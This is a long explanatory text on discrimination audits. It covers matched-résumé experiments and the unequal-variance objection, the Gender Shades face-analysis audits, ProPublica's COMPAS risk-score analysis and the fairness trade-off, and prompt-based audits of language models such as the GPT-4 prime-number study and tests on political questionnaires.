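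To name companies, the researchers had to run 108 tests, and running so many can produce false alarms. They limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the companies flagged, to 5 per cent. They flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of these to be a mistake. At the same limit, they flagged only one company for sex discrimination, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

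The racial and gender gaps varied little with which outside software companies used to run their application sites. Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between companies.

### The unequal-variance objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even if the résumés are identical and employers consider both groups equally good on average. Suppose an employer accepts an applicant when the quality shown on the résumé plus the quality it does not show reaches 1. The unseen part has a mean of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The employer has no preference for either group. If q is the résumé quality, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of applicants who pass is

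Φ((q − 1) / σ).

| Résumé quality | Group A (σ = 1) | Group B (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |

Very high and very low values of the unseen part are both more common in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé passes only if the unseen part is very high, so group B passes more often. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the unseen part is very low, so group B also fails more often. A researcher would therefore report discrimination against A after sending out weak résumés, but discrimination against B after sending strong ones to the same employer.

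The difference in spread can also hide real discrimination. If the employer marks everyone in group B down by 0.3, 19 per cent of weak résumés from B still pass, compared with 16 per cent of those from A. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the employer favours group B.

Researchers seldom know how strong their résumés are for a given job, because they do not see the real applicants. Weak résumés bring few callbacks, which reduces statistical power, but employers may reject very strong ones as overqualified.

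### A remedy and its assumptions

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) shows that researchers can separate the employer's penalty from the difference in spread by varying the quality of the résumés. When the pass rates in the example are converted back to values on the normal scale, group A rises from −1 to 1 as résumé quality goes from 0 to 2, and group B rises from −0.67 to 0.67. A's rise is 1.5 times B's, so B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's. Multiplying B's values by 1.5 makes them equal to A's, so there is no penalty. If the employer did mark B down by 0.3, B's values would be −0.87 and 0.47. Multiplied by 1.5, they become −1.3 and 0.7, each 0.3 below A's, which is the penalty.

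Neumark estimates the penalty and the ratio jointly, using a heteroskedastic probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread of the unseen part to differ between groups. The method assumes that employers accept anyone above a threshold and that the unseen part follows a known type of distribution, here the normal. Employers cannot see this part either, so Neumark suggests that they may guess it at random, with guesses that vary as much within each group as the true values do.

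The most contestable assumption is that employers value at least some qualifications equally in both groups of applicants. An analyst with data on several qualifications can partly test this. If only the spread differs, the effect of every qualification should differ between the groups by the same factor.

The data from the Boston and Chicago experiment suit the method because the résumés varied in quality. Under white names, callbacks rose from 8.5 per cent for weaker résumés to 10.8 per cent for stronger ones, but under Black names they rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. In Neumark's model, the smaller rise points to a wider spread of unseen quality among Black applicants. Another explanation, suggested by Bertrand and Mullainathan, is that employers with a large pile of résumés may stop reading when they see a Black name. Qualifications would then count for less on those résumés, contrary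 to the method's assumption. The test might miss this if all the qualifications lost value in similar proportion. Neumark accepts that passing the test is not conclusive but considers such a false pass unlikely when there are many qualifications. In simulations of one violation of the assumption, the method got the size of the penalty wrong but not its direction.

With these data, the method gives an estimated penalty for a Black name of 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the controls and the sample, compared with 3.0 in the simple analysis. The correction therefore gives no reason to think that the original experiment exaggerated discrimination. But the standard errors are about 4 points, and the data are also compatible with equal spreads.

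In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the remedy to ten studies. The evidence of discrimination held up in the four housing studies. In the six job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

Some of these changes reflect lost precision. In a Belgian study with 736 applications, a gap of 8 points against Turkish names became an advantage of 4, but the standard error was 7, so the data do not clearly rule out the original gap. For Greek names in Canada, the estimated penalty grew from 3.5 to 17 points but was no longer statistically significant because the standard error rose to 21.

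How much the objection matters depends on the audit's criterion. Kline and colleagues want to measure unequal treatment, whatever the motive. By that standard, an employer who accepts 25 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other on identical résumés has treated them unequally. Neumark argues that the legal literature does not count treatment based on differences in spread as discrimination, and that the gap arises only because the invented applicants all have similar résumés. Real applicants vary much more, so the gap in the experiment may not carry over to them. For an auditor who only asks whether the employer reacted to the name, the objection therefore mainly concerns external validity.

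### What a name signals

An employer may infer more than ethnic origin from a name. Kline and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2017 study by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, on how parents' income and education vary between names within the same racial group. If employers respond to the social class a name suggests, an audit that reports the result as racial discrimination has a problem with construct validity.

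Choosing the most distinctive names can make this problem worse. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the education of mothers in Massachusetts who had given their daughters the names used in the experiment. Among these mothers, 92 per cent of the white women and 61 per cent of the Black women had finished high school, a gap of 31 points. Among all mothers of girls in the state, the figures were 84 and 70 per cent, a gap of 14 points.

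Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class rather than race by comparing names within each combination of race and sex. If class mattered, names given by better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks, but the correlation was negative in all four groups. Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2 per cent and Latonya 9.1 per cent, although the mothers of Aishas were much more likely to have finished high school. This is weak evidence against a class effect, because each group had at most nine names and none of the correlations was significant. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and sent far more applications, and they also found no significant differences between names within a group.

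Neither comparison would detect an employer who assumes that everyone with a Black name is poor. But American law forbids employers from basing hiring decisions on stereotypes about race, so an auditor could still count this as racial discrimination.

### Changing one attribute alone

Even if a name signalled only ethnic origin, researchers would still disagree about what the experiment measures. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument Vecchione and colleagues summarise, deny that sex or race is an isolated attribute that an experimenter can change without changing anything else about the person. Being a woman or being Black affects how others treat a person, which can in turn affect the education, jobs and interests on a résumé. A researcher who holds these constant may remove part of what the study was meant to examine.

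Researchers hold qualifications constant because an employer could otherwise blame any gap in treatment on differences in them. If two sets of applications differ only in the names, and employers systematically treat the sets differently, the names must have caused the difference.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which the decision-maker takes a protected attribute into account, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral procedure produces worse outcomes for one group. Changing only the name tests for disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that penalised résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". If such a tool ignored first names, swapping Anna for Jonas would show no difference, even though the tool still put women at a disadvantage. An auditor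 could detect this by adding the women's chess club to one résumé in each pair, but in 2021 Vecchione and colleagues knew of no algorithm audit that had run such an experiment.

Auditors can avoid some of the confusion by reporting exactly what they changed. Bertrand and Mullainathan write about racial differences for convenience, but say that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds.

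### From employers to algorithms

Auditors can test algorithms with random assignment and matched pairs, as they test employers, and auditors of language models now swap names in much the same way. Queries to an algorithm are usually much cheaper than applications to employers, and they can be repeated. The women's association could submit the same pair of profiles many times to measure the noise, then raise both candidates' qualifications in small steps to see whether the gap changes sign. If the ranking model returns a score, the association can also compare average scores. A difference in spread around the same mean then creates no gap, because the candidates don't have to pass a threshold. Neumark makes a similar point about audits of prices.

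Earlier queries may change later answers. Employers who receive several similar résumés may become suspicious, so Kline and colleagues left one or two days between pairs. Other researchers send each employer only one application, which lowers the risk of detection but means they can't compare how the same employer treats different candidates. A platform may delete duplicate profiles or adjust its results in response to the auditor's clicks. One invented candidate may also push another down the list just by appearing on it.

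Vecchione and colleagues argue that algorithm auditors could learn more from the older field experiments, including from their weaknesses. One weakness is that the experiments usually measure a single stage, such as the callback. In a review of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 covered job offers, and these showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, a fair ranking on a job site would not guarantee fair invitations, because employers still choose whom to contact.

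Algorithm auditors also often compare outcomes between existing groups without describing the people in the data. Such comparisons are open to population bias, whereas readers of a matched-pair study know that both groups had the same résumés. For example, a consultancy that found no bias in an assessment tool from the hiring company HireVue gave no details of the data set it used.

Many early audits also gave the affected communities a larger role. Residents organised surveys and collected the data themselves, with training from researchers, and some groups later discussed the findings with the organisations they had audited. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may produce less consistent data than a centrally controlled team. As one solution, they propose that communities identify possible problems and researchers then test for them systematically.

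## Tests against known answers: face analysis and criminal risk scores

Matched applications can show that an employer reacted to a name, but nobody knows which applicant the employer should have called back. Other systems give answers that an auditor can check. The auditor can find out whether software correctly guessed a person's sex from a photograph, or whether a defendant who was forecast to commit another crime did so, and then compare error rates between groups. The two best-known audits of this kind examined face-analysis software and a criminal risk score. Both found large gaps, and each time a company replied that the auditors had measured the wrong thing.

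### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The existing test collections contained too few people with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women.

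The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They determined each person's sex from their name, title and photograph.

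In April and May 2017 the services mislabelled these shares of each group:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the collection but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. Overall error rates don't show this disparity, and they also depend on who is in the collection. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same error rates for each group would give IBM's service an overall error rate of about 5 per cent instead of 12.

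Photo quality was a possible confounder, because the European portraits tended to have a higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were uniform and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. The services mislabelled between 24 and 36 per cent of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only 27 lighter-skinned women, so by the rule of three their true error rate could be as high as 11 per cent, which would still be considerably lower than the rate for darker-skinned women.

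Photo quality is thus an unlikely explanation, but skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Comparing error rates can show where the systems fail, but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the companies' training data.

The paper's main table also appears to swap the names "positive predictive value" (PPV) and "true positive rate". Under PPV, it gives the share of each group that the software labelled correctly. PPV normally means the share of positive answers that are correct, which here would be the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. Microsoft's service labelled about 505 of the 566 women and 18 of the 704 men as female. Its PPV for "female" was therefore about 505 out of 523, close to the 96.5 per cent that the table lists as the true positive rate. The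 error rates by group are still correct.

### The re-audit and Amazon's objections

In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran the test again. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Microsoft's rate was now 1.5 per cent and IBM's was 17 per cent. The two researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller company, mislabelled 22.5 per cent. Neither service mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

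There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had improved less than the companies the first audit named. Without that comparison, the results can't show that naming a company leads it to improve. Some of the gains may also be limited to this set of portraits, since the first paper contained enough information for a company to assemble the same set and tune its software to it.

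When the results came out in January 2019, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud division AWS, objected in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested face analysis and drawn conclusions about face recognition. Face analysis describes a face, for example as smiling, bearded or female. Face recognition checks whether two photographs show the same person, and police use it to look for suspects. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the press coverage.

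The distinction is sound, because an error rate of 31 per cent in guessing sex does not show how often Rekognition would match an innocent person with a police photograph. But Amazon also sold face analysis, and the finding stands for that product.

Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separately tested 189 face recognition algorithms. It found that, depending on the algorithm, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. According to the AWS post, nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside Amazon's servers, so outsiders had to test it by sending queries.

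Amazon also objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Rekognition returns a confidence score with each answer, and customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose. Amazon had used this argument the year before, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people under arrest. According to the CCTV User Group (2018), Amazon replied that the ACLU had kept the default threshold of 80 per cent, whereas the company recommended 99 per cent for police work.

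Amazon advised police to use a 99 per cent threshold when matching faces, but the re-audit tested how faces were labelled by sex. The researchers should still have stated their threshold, because an error rate is hard to interpret without it. *Gender Shades* had accepted whichever label scored higher, which amounts to no threshold.

A higher threshold also replaces some errors with missing answers. Suppose a service classifies 100 darker-skinned women and gets 31 wrong. With a high threshold, it might answer for only 50 of them and get 2 wrong. The error rate drops from 31 to 4 per cent, but half the women get no answer. If the service still answers for 95 of 100 lighter-skinned men, the inequality has moved from the error rate to the share of people who get no answer.

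A strict confidence threshold probably explains a discrepancy in IBM's results. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, against 17 per cent in the re-audit, but it counted only answers with a confidence above 99 per cent. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would have excluded more answers for darker-skinned women. An auditor can avoid this dispute by publishing the error rate and the share of missing answers at several thresholds.

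Not every customer follows the recommended threshold. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office in Washington County that used no threshold. A test without a threshold reflects how such a customer uses the system.

Two further objections concern Amazon's progress. The company had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the re-audit, so the result may not have applied to the version on sale in January. Amazon also ran its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found "no significant difference" in accuracy between the groups. A test of that size would be very unlikely to miss a gap of 31 points, so either the new version was much better or the images or the threshold made the task easier. The post gives no error rates, so an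 outsider cannot tell which.

In another test, Amazon compared portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. It did not report how many genuine matches the software would miss at that setting, or any results by group.

In 2023 NIST split its vendor tests into one programme for face recognition and another for face analysis, and both were still taking new algorithms in 2025. The analysis programme includes age estimation, which can be checked against a date of birth, a more reliable reference than a judgement of someone's appearance. In 2024 NIST reported that the six algorithms it tested almost always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

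### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk score from the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant. It uses 137 items from a questionnaire to rate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, audited it without querying it. They used public records requests to obtain the scores of more than 11,000 people whom the authorities in Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. They then searched court, jail and prison records up to 1 April 2016 to see who had been arrested again.

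The journalists counted scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe calls medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years. Their analysis covered 7,214 people. The false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest who had received such a score, was 44.8 per cent for Black defendants and 23.5 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score, was about 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

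Northpointe replied with a different comparison, which looked only at defendants who scored 5 or more. Among them, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again within two years. A high score therefore meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups, and the company considered the instrument unbiased.

### The missing cut-off

ProPublica should have excluded people whom the county assessed after 1 April 2014, so that it could follow everyone for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, sorted the file by assessment date and found 998 people assessed after that day, all with a new arrest. ProPublica had kept anyone with two years of records or a new arrest within two years, so its rule removed only the late entrants who had not been arrested again.

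Without the 998, the file contains 6,216 people, of whom 2,253 had a new arrest within two years, a rate of 36.2 per cent. ProPublica's rate was (2,253 + 998) / (6,216 + 998), or 45.1 per cent. The mistake affected some of the other figures as well:

| | New arrest within two years | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, ProPublica's file | 51% | 44.8% | 63% |
| Black defendants, corrected | 43% | 44.8% | 55% |
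| White defendants, ProPublica's file | 39% | 23.5% | 59% |
| White defendants, corrected | 30% | 23.5% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates stay exactly the same because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had applied the cut-off to these people correctly. The false negative rates hardly change because the 998 had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders, with 62 per cent scoring 5 or more, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

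The PPV falls in both groups because it depends on how many reoffenders the file contains. The gap between the groups grows from four points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that a high score means the same for everyone.

This was an evaluation error. Barenstein could correct it because ProPublica had published its data, but the correction took three years. By then, Northpointe had used the faulty file for its reply, and many computer scientists had used it to test new definitions of fairness.

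### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the dispute with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.
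- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose an instrument has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. Because the FNR is 0.4, the instrument labels 300 of them high-risk. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone labelled high-risk, so another 200 people are labelled wrongly. These 200 are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 200/500, or 40 per cent.

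In the second group 400 people reoffend. The instrument labels 240 of them high-risk, along with 160 people who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 160/600, or 27 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, and the instrument misses 40 per cent of reoffenders. But people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group.

In ProPublica's file the base rates were 51 and 39 per cent. With base rates this different, an imperfect instrument with the same PPV for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Northpointe had compared the PPVs and ProPublica had compared the error rates, and each had described its own measure correctly. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores of 8 and above as high, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off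 too.

A developer can choose which inequality to accept. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants at the same PPV, the instrument would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Setting different cut-offs for the two groups could equalise the error rates, but a high score would then mean a different risk for each group.

The equation doesn't determine which measure is fair. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend, which is the PPV, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that sends everyone with a high score to prison for 12 months and lets everyone else go free. Under this rule, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average and white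 ones 2.8. Real judges don't follow the score so mechanically, and ProPublica's error rates don't show how much it influenced them.

Accuracy can also be measured in different ways. Northpointe put the quality of COMPAS at 70 per cent. Krafft and Zweig point out in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* that this figure refers to pairs. If one person who reoffended and one who did not are drawn at random, the one who reoffended has the higher score 70 per cent of the time. This differs from a court's decision, which does not involve choosing between two defendants.

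Krafft and Zweig constructed an example in which 100 people are ranked from highest to lowest risk and ten of them reoffend, those in places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. The ranking correctly orders 630 of the 900 possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, or 70 per cent, but only two of the top ten people reoffend. They found the same pattern in ProPublica's data for serious offences such as assault and robbery, where COMPAS ordered about 70 per cent of the pairs correctly but only 20 per cent of the people in the high-risk class committed such an offence again.

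### Calibration, age and race

Anthony Flores and two co-authors argued in 2016 that ProPublica should have tested for calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, white), for every score s.

Here Y = 1 means reoffending and S is the score. They found that COMPAS meets this condition, and Chouldechova also found that it does, at least approximately. This is good evidence that a score of 7 means the same chance of reoffending for a Black defendant as for a white one. It does not refute the gap in error rates, which would exist even with perfect calibration as long as a larger share of one group has high scores.

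ProPublica's journalists also ran a regression and found that Black defendants had higher scores even with age, criminal record and other factors held constant. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that this regression assumed a straight-line relation between age and score, when the real relation is curved. They examined the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record. That score fell by 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 per year up to 50 and by 0.021 per year after that.

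The Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than the white ones, so a regression that captures the effect of age badly can attribute part of that effect to race. ProPublica's published code sorted people into three age bands rather than fitting a straight line, but bands as wide as 25 to 45 also leave much of the effect of age uncontrolled. Chouldechova's own regression does fit a straight line, so the same doubt applies to its estimate that, with age, sex, record and charge held constant, the odds of a high score were 1.7 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones.

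After subtracting the effect of age from the COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the remainder from people's criminal records, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. With one flexible statistical model, it reduced the typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that, after accounting for age and criminal record, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

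They acknowledge that this conclusion is also tentative. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction. One of the missing items, which asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, could act as a proxy for race.

Rudin and colleagues go further and reject the error rates as evidence of bias. They show that a simple model based on age alone is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They also argue that ProPublica, by controlling for age and criminal record in its regression, treated both as legitimate grounds for a higher score. The objection is strong against a claim of disparate treatment, which the error rates alone cannot support. It is weaker against a claim of disparate impact, because someone who receives a high score for being young and then commits no crime is still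 harmed by it.

Barenstein and Chouldechova both reproduced ProPublica's gap in error rates from the data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) is therefore too sweeping when it states, citing Flores, Rudin and Northpointe, that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". The critics weakened the explanation of the gap and gave reasons to prefer another measure of fairness.

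Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score. The cause could be a wrong entry in the questionnaire, a mistake in the calculation or a feature of the formula. The questionnaire has 137 items, so a 1 per cent error rate in data entry would produce more than one mistake per form on average. An auditor who has only the final scores cannot tell these causes apart, although a court would need a different remedy for each.

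### Rearrest and reoffending

All these calculations treat a new arrest as proof of a new crime and the lack of an arrest as proof of good conduct. Both assumptions can be wrong, because police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. The share of reoffenders who escape arrest is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because someone who commits several crimes risks arrest each time, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

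If the police missed the same share of reoffenders in every group, the measured error rates would still be wrong, and if the shares differ, an auditor can find bias where there is none. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 who reoffend. In both groups, the instrument gives a high score to 300 of the reoffenders and to 150 of the others, so it treats the groups identically. The police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 60 per cent in group B, whatever their scores:

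| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| High scores with a new arrest | 240 | 180 |
| High scores without a new arrest | 210 | 270 |
| Measured PPV | 53% | 40% |
| Measured false positive rate | 35% | 39% |

The actual PPV is 67 per cent and the actual false positive rate is 30 per cent in both groups. The auditor, who sees only arrests, would report that the instrument exaggerates the risk in group B. The base rates would also appear to differ, at 40 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

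In Broward County, then, ProPublica may have underestimated the gap in false positive rates if the police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, or overestimated it if they were less likely to. Barenstein's correction does not address this problem, which comes from the arrest records themselves. The calibration test by Flores and his co-authors does not avoid it either, because it used the same arrests.

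## Prompting language models: audits of chatbots and hiring tools

Face-analysis software picks one of two labels, so an auditor who knows the right answers can count the mistakes. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes free text in reply to an instruction called a prompt, and its reply to the same prompt may vary. One person can run thousands of tests in an afternoon at little cost, but several widely reported findings turned out to depend on how the auditors had worded the prompts.

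### Templates, repeats and scoring

Suppose the job site adds a language model that reads profiles and advises employers on whom to invite. To test it, the association writes a template, which is a prompt with gaps: "Here is the profile of [name], who is applying for the post of [job]. Should the employer invite this person? Answer yes or no." A program fills the gaps, sends the prompts and stores the answers. With 50 profiles, 20 names and five wordings of the question, and each prompt sent ten times, the association collects 50,000 answers.

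Repeating a prompt measures how much the answers vary by chance. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from the probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and when it is near zero the model almost always picks the most probable piece.

Repeating the same prompts can't replace using different wordings. If a tenth of all variation comes from differences between the five wordings, each with 10,000 answers, the design effect is about 1,000. The 50,000 answers then estimate how often the model recommends an invitation about as precisely as 50 independent answers would. The estimated gap between women and men loses less precision because each wording affects both sexes, unless the wording changes the gap itself.

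The auditor must also decide how to score answers that are neither yes nor no, such as a request for more information or a statement that the model doesn't make hiring decisions. Dropping these answers can hide a difference, as deleting the empty cells did in the association's spreadsheet.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In July 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions that OpenAI had frozen in March and June by asking them whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

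All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, for which the right answer is "no", and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the default answer had changed and both versions were equally bad at the task.

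Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. Their revised paper gives enough detail to work out the results for each kind of number:

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version did give the same answer almost every time. But the March version correctly labelled 70 per cent of the composite numbers, which doesn't fit the claim that it nearly always answered "prime".

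Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Of all the composites in that range, 82 per cent are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and only about 5 per cent pass Narayanan and Kapoor's filter. The March version could therefore have reached 70 per cent by recognising small divisors and still have failed on nearly all the hard cases.

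Neither set of numbers shows that GPT-4 had lost a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do under some prompt) from its behaviour (what it does under a particular prompt). Companies regularly adjust behaviour through further training, called fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress a capability.

The prompt in this test told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote four, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version no longer writing out its steps. To test capability, an auditor has to try several prompts and look for the best result. Users who rely on one fixed prompt have more reason to care about behaviour, and for them the change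 was real.

The programming test had a different fault. Chen and colleagues took 50 exercises from the website LeetCode and sent the model's answers unedited to the site's automatic checker. The March version passed 52 per cent and the June version 10 per cent. The June version had added marks around its code to format it for display on a web page, and the checker rejected them. Without the marks, the June version passed 70 per cent and the March version still passed 52.

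With only 50 exercises, even this apparent improvement could be due to chance. The prompt had asked for code only, so adding the extra marks was a failure to follow instructions, but not evidence of worse programming. The researchers could correct this evaluation error using the stored answers. The all-prime test was an execution error, and they had to collect new data to fix it.

Other parts of the study were more careful. The researchers chose exercises whose solutions had first appeared online in December 2022 or later, because a model may have memorised older ones. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) cited a coding test on which GPT-4 solved every problem published before 5 September 2021 and none published later. Chen and colleagues also measured a noise floor, the share of answers that changed when they ran the same version twice. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model,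 the noise floor on an opinion survey was 2.8 per cent in March and 7 per cent in June, while 27 per cent of its answers changed between March and June.

### Political questionnaires

In the same survey, the share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent, because the June version usually replied that it had no personal opinions. An auditor placing such a model on a political scale has to decide how to treat these replies.

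In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) reported that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They asked ChatGPT to respond to each statement as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. ChatGPT's own answers resembled those it gave as a Democrat.

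In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected, among other things, that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. Motoki and colleagues had reasoned that it belonged to the series on which OpenAI had based ChatGPT. Testing a different model leaves a gap between the evidence and the claim about ChatGPT, but it may not have affected the result.

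Narayanan and Kapoor also reported a more damaging finding by another critic, Colin Fraser. When the prompt named the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" answers mostly agreed with the Republican. The researchers had shuffled the order of the statements but not of the parties, so party order was a confounder in all 100 rounds. Running more rounds made the estimate more precise but did not remove this error.

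They had also put all the statements into one prompt, so the model's earlier answers were part of the input for each later one. AI Snake Oil reports strong evidence that, after a while, the model gave the same answer to everything. Asking each question in a separate session would have prevented this.

Finally, the prompt required a choice for every statement and did not allow explanations. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked for opinions directly, GPT-4 declined to give one on 52 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 33. Both models answered about 80 per cent of the time when they were told to choose one of the four options.

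### What happens without a forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of the studies had forced the models to choose an option. The team then gave the test to ten models with the four options but no pressure to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only six were outright refusals.

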